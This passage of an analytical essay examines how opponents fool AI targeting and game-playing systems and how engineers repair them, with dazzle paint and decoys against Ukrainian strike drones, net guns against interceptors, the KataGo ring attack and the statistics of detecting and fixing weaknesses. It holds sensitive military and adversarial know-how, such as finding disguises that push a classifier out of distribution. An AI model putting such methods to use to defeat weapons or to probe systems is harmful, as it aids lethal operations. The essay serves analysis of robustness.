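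In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that the paint pushes vehicles out of distribution, meaning that they no longer look like the images the software trained on. But the reports contain no measurements of how well this works, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Paint does little to hide a truck from a thermal camera, and a human still authorises each strike, according to Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology organisation. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* adds that the stripes could make trucks easier for a human operator to see. Even a pro-Russian commentator cited by Sing Tao Headline thinks the paint is unlikely to have much effect.

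Training the software on every imaginable colour scheme could make it mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained to find military buses should not also flag school buses. Very broad domain randomisation makes a robot over-cautious, but a targeting system that generalises too broadly may kill civilians.

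Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which the software sees a target that isn't there. Russia has painted the outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. In 2023, photographs revealed that it had also placed tyres on the wings of real aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her remark is better evidence than most that such tricks affect real software, but she gave no figures. Any image classifier could make this mistake, however it was trained.

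The contest closest to the drone experiments described earlier is between interceptors and their targets. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* reports that the Ukrainian company SkyFall trained the software of its P1-Sun interceptor on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. This was again training on recordings rather than self-play. The company also practises with replicas of Russia's Shahed drones but could not launch enough of them to train the system fully. It claims dozens of AI-assisted hits since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions.

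Russian drones have begun firing nets at interceptor drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones*. This follows Russian experiments in 2024 with ways to protect reconnaissance drones. Some Russian drones also have dazzle paint, presumably to confuse interceptors, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026). Neither report suggests that the interceptors had learned by self-play.

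An opponent in the field may be able to do something the simulation left out, such as fire a net gun. In Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' pursuit experiments, the evader could only fly away, so the pursuer had no reason to avoid approaching from where a net might be fired. Even if the simulation modelled aerodynamics, sensors and motors perfectly, a pursuer trained this way could still fly into a net.

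### The repair cycle

To fix a policy after an opponent finds a weakness, engineers have to detect the weakness, reproduce it in the simulator, retrain and test the policy, and send the new version to the machines in use.

Drone operators can take a long time to notice that an opponent has found a weakness. Suppose a drone hits 60% of ordinary trucks but only 30% of trucks with a new paint scheme. If one truck in ten has the paint, the overall hit rate falls from 60% to 57%. The operators would need about 1,700 attacks to have an 80% chance of noticing this fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they think to count painted trucks separately, about 20 attacks on those trucks are enough. Detection therefore depends heavily on recording what the opponent did, as well as whether the attack succeeded. That is difficult when the drone doesn't return, because the operators may not know whether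 it was lost to a jammer, a net or a flat battery.

A weakness is easiest to reproduce when the simulator already contains what the opponent used. The DeepMind team recorded the path of each real ball, then searched for the starting position, speed and spin that made a simulated ball follow the same path. The team added these balls to the training set and could give extra weight to those the robot had failed to return. KataGo's developer similarly started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in the ring attack.

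A net gun is harder to simulate, because engineers must first model how far the net flies, how it opens and what it does to a propeller. Errors in this model can create new simulator artefacts. For example, if the simulated net has twice the range of the real one, the policy may learn to stay too far away to catch anything.

A retrained policy must still handle older tricks, since the opponent can return to them. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, each new version of KataGo could still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from every round. DeepMind's robot avoids the problem by keeping 17 separate skills, so training a new one does not overwrite the others.

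Self-play has an advantage at this stage. Once the simulator contains a net gun, both sides can explore when to fire it, how to dodge it and how to make the other side waste its shot. Software trained on recordings can't learn from these situations until somebody records them.

A useful test of a repair needs an attacker that is free to look for new weaknesses, because a test against the old trick alone can make the repair look much better than it is. After KataGo had trained on positions from the ring attack, it never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, using 8% as much computing as the defence had taken, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92%. Another attacker found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

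The nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to attack. The project's web page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a new adversary beat the final version in 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions before each move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. A different adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The training protected KataGo from some attackers but not others, which a single win rate would not have shown.

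A software-only update may take very little time to send out. Engineers could update the AI on the X-62A within hours, for example. Hardware changes take longer. Sony's team upgraded two of Ace's motors and removed more than 4 kilograms from its base before the robot could beat professionals consistently.

### Who adapts faster

The time that each side needs matters more than the success of any single repair. Suppose that after each repair the opponent takes $A$ days to find and field a new trick, and the engineers then take $R$ days to repair the policy again. The share of time in which the opponent has a working trick is

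$$\frac{R}{A+R}$$

If opponents take 14 days to find a new weakness and engineers take 14 days to fix it, the policy is vulnerable half the time. If the engineers take only 2 days, it is vulnerable 12.5% of the time. Humphreys describes a similar cycle for dazzle paint, in which the software needs to be retrained on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and then the other side can change the paint. This cycle may have already begun, because a truck with a swirling pattern appeared soon after the first stripes.

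The published times are sparse.

| System | How it learned | Time for opponents to respond | Time to repair or improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Self-play | Known only in computing, under 14% of KataGo's own | New attacks still worked after three months of retraining in 2024 |
| DeepMind's robot | Returning recorded balls | One or two games | About two weeks per training cycle |
| Ace | Returning shots, including recorded ones | Some players won at their first meeting | About eight months to win its first game against a professional |
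| DARPA's detector | Recordings of people walking | One day | Unpublished |
| Hornet drone | Footage of vehicles | A few months at most | Unpublished |

DeepMind's figure of two weeks per cycle is an average, since the team completed seven cycles of rally training in three months. The Hornet entry is based on the assumption that the paint was a response to that drone, which came into use in spring 2026.

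In these cases, opponents usually responded faster than engineers made repairs, but the comparison is biased in the opponents' favor. A trick counts as a success if it works once, while a repair has to work against everyone and preserve what the policy could already do. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a cardboard box that fooled a machine than about the disguises that failed.

No one has independently measured how fast each side is adapting in Ukraine. Infobae reports that a spokesperson for Brave1 acknowledged that the Russians were adapting but said that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 has an obvious interest in saying so. A new Ukrainian defence AI centre, A1, is meant to turn front-line recordings into updated drone software more quickly, according to *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, a summary of a British report published by the Russian site VPK.name. The summary doesn't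 give the time an update takes.

### Why an opponent may fail to find a weakness

Wang and colleagues had far better access to KataGo than an enemy would have to a weapon. They could run its network on any position and play as many training games as their computing resources allowed. The attack took the equivalent of up to about 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. An opponent in the field can observe the policy only in combat, and may lose a vehicle each time.

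The statistics that make a weakness slow to detect also make it slow for opponents to find. Suppose a truck's crew has 20 disguises to choose from, and only one works, cutting the drone's hit rate from 60% to 30%. Telling whether a disguise works takes about 20 attacks, so finding the right one by testing them one at a time would take about 200 attacks on average. By then, the engineers may have retrained the drone's software for other reasons and changed which disguise works.

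But a weapon in wide use gives the enemy many chances to learn its weaknesses. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 alone, according to Vesti.bg. People can also shorten the search by reasoning about what the system must have seen in training, as the Marines did. And an enemy who recovers an intact drone may be able to run its software repeatedly, much as Wang and colleagues ran KataGo.

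An exploit is also easier to copy than to discover. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player who worked on the project, learned the ring attack and used it without a computer's help to beat one of the top programs on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games, according to the project's page *Human games*. One well-equipped attacker can therefore find a trick that many others can use without access.

Training against varied opponents remains the best-supported defence. DeepMind's robot faced more than 50 people during its training cycles. Each group exposed gaps that the next cycle could address, and the robot was still improving when the team stopped. The three Go defences had far less variety. Most of the attacks that reliably beat them were versions of the same ring attack, and KataGo's developer made a similar point in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the project. The remaining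 weakness is narrow, which can be encouraging, but it is also worrying that a superhuman program could not learn from many examples to avoid a trap that beginners can learn to avoid.

Varying a policy's choices can also make it harder for opponents to study. Ace chooses among nine combinations of aim and spin during a match, partly to be less predictable. An equilibrium strategy that mixes its options offers more protection, but only against opponent actions that the simulator contained.

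### Two sides trained in different simulators

If both sides in a conflict use learned policies, each side will probably have trained its policy in its own simulator, based on its own assumptions about the enemy. Each policy may then face behavior outside its training distribution.

In theory, this need not matter. Suppose one side's loss is always the other's gain, and let $v$ be the win rate that side A can guarantee with perfect play in the real contest. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the largest errors in the win rates of the two simulators. If each side plays an equilibrium strategy from its own simulator, A's real win rate $u$ satisfies

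$$v - 2e_A \;\leq\; u \;\leq\; v + 2e_B$$

A's simulator gives a guaranteed win rate at most $e_A$ below $v$, and A's strategy can lose at most another $e_A$ on real machines, so A's win rate is at least $v - 2e_A$. The same reasoning limits B's losses. If $v$ is 50% and the simulator error is 5 points for A and 15 points for B, A wins between 40% and 80% of the time. Each side's worst case depends on the quality of its own simulator, and these limits hold even if neither side has played against the other's policy or knows how it was trained.

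Like the earlier $2e$ bound, this result requires each simulator to contain every option the enemy can use. It also requires both sides to reach an equilibrium, and KataGo shows how far self-play can fall short of one even when the rules are exact. The result also fails when both sides can lose together.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other and have to swerve at the last moment. In A's simulator, every aircraft learned to swerve to its own right, so copies of A's policy always pass safely. In B's simulator, every aircraft learned to swerve to its own left, which works equally well. When A meets B, both swerve towards the same side and collide. They collide because they learned different conventions, even though each policy had a perfect safety record in its own simulator and both simulators could have had perfect physics.

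Differences between simulated and real physics add to the problem. In the drone races, an opponent that transferred badly made a better drone crash, even though both had trained in the same simulator. The confusion may hurt either side, and a side could accidentally benefit from its own poor engineering.

Policies trained separately can still share weaknesses. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring attack also works against other superhuman Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. A side that attacks its own policy in simulation may therefore find tricks that also work on the enemy's policy. This seems most likely when both sides train in similar ways and the weakness comes from the training method. Weaknesses that come from a particular simulator's physics are less likely to be shared, and the Go result doesn't test this because the programs all learned from essentially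 the same rules.

None of the hardware contests described earlier matched policies trained in different simulators, and the eight AlphaDogfight teams all competed in the same simulator. A league could partly make up for this by including opponents trained with altered physics, sensors and rewards, so that a policy encounters unfamiliar behaviour before it is used against a real enemy. But the enemy's simulator will remain secret, and the enemy's policy may become unfamiliar again each time it is retrained.
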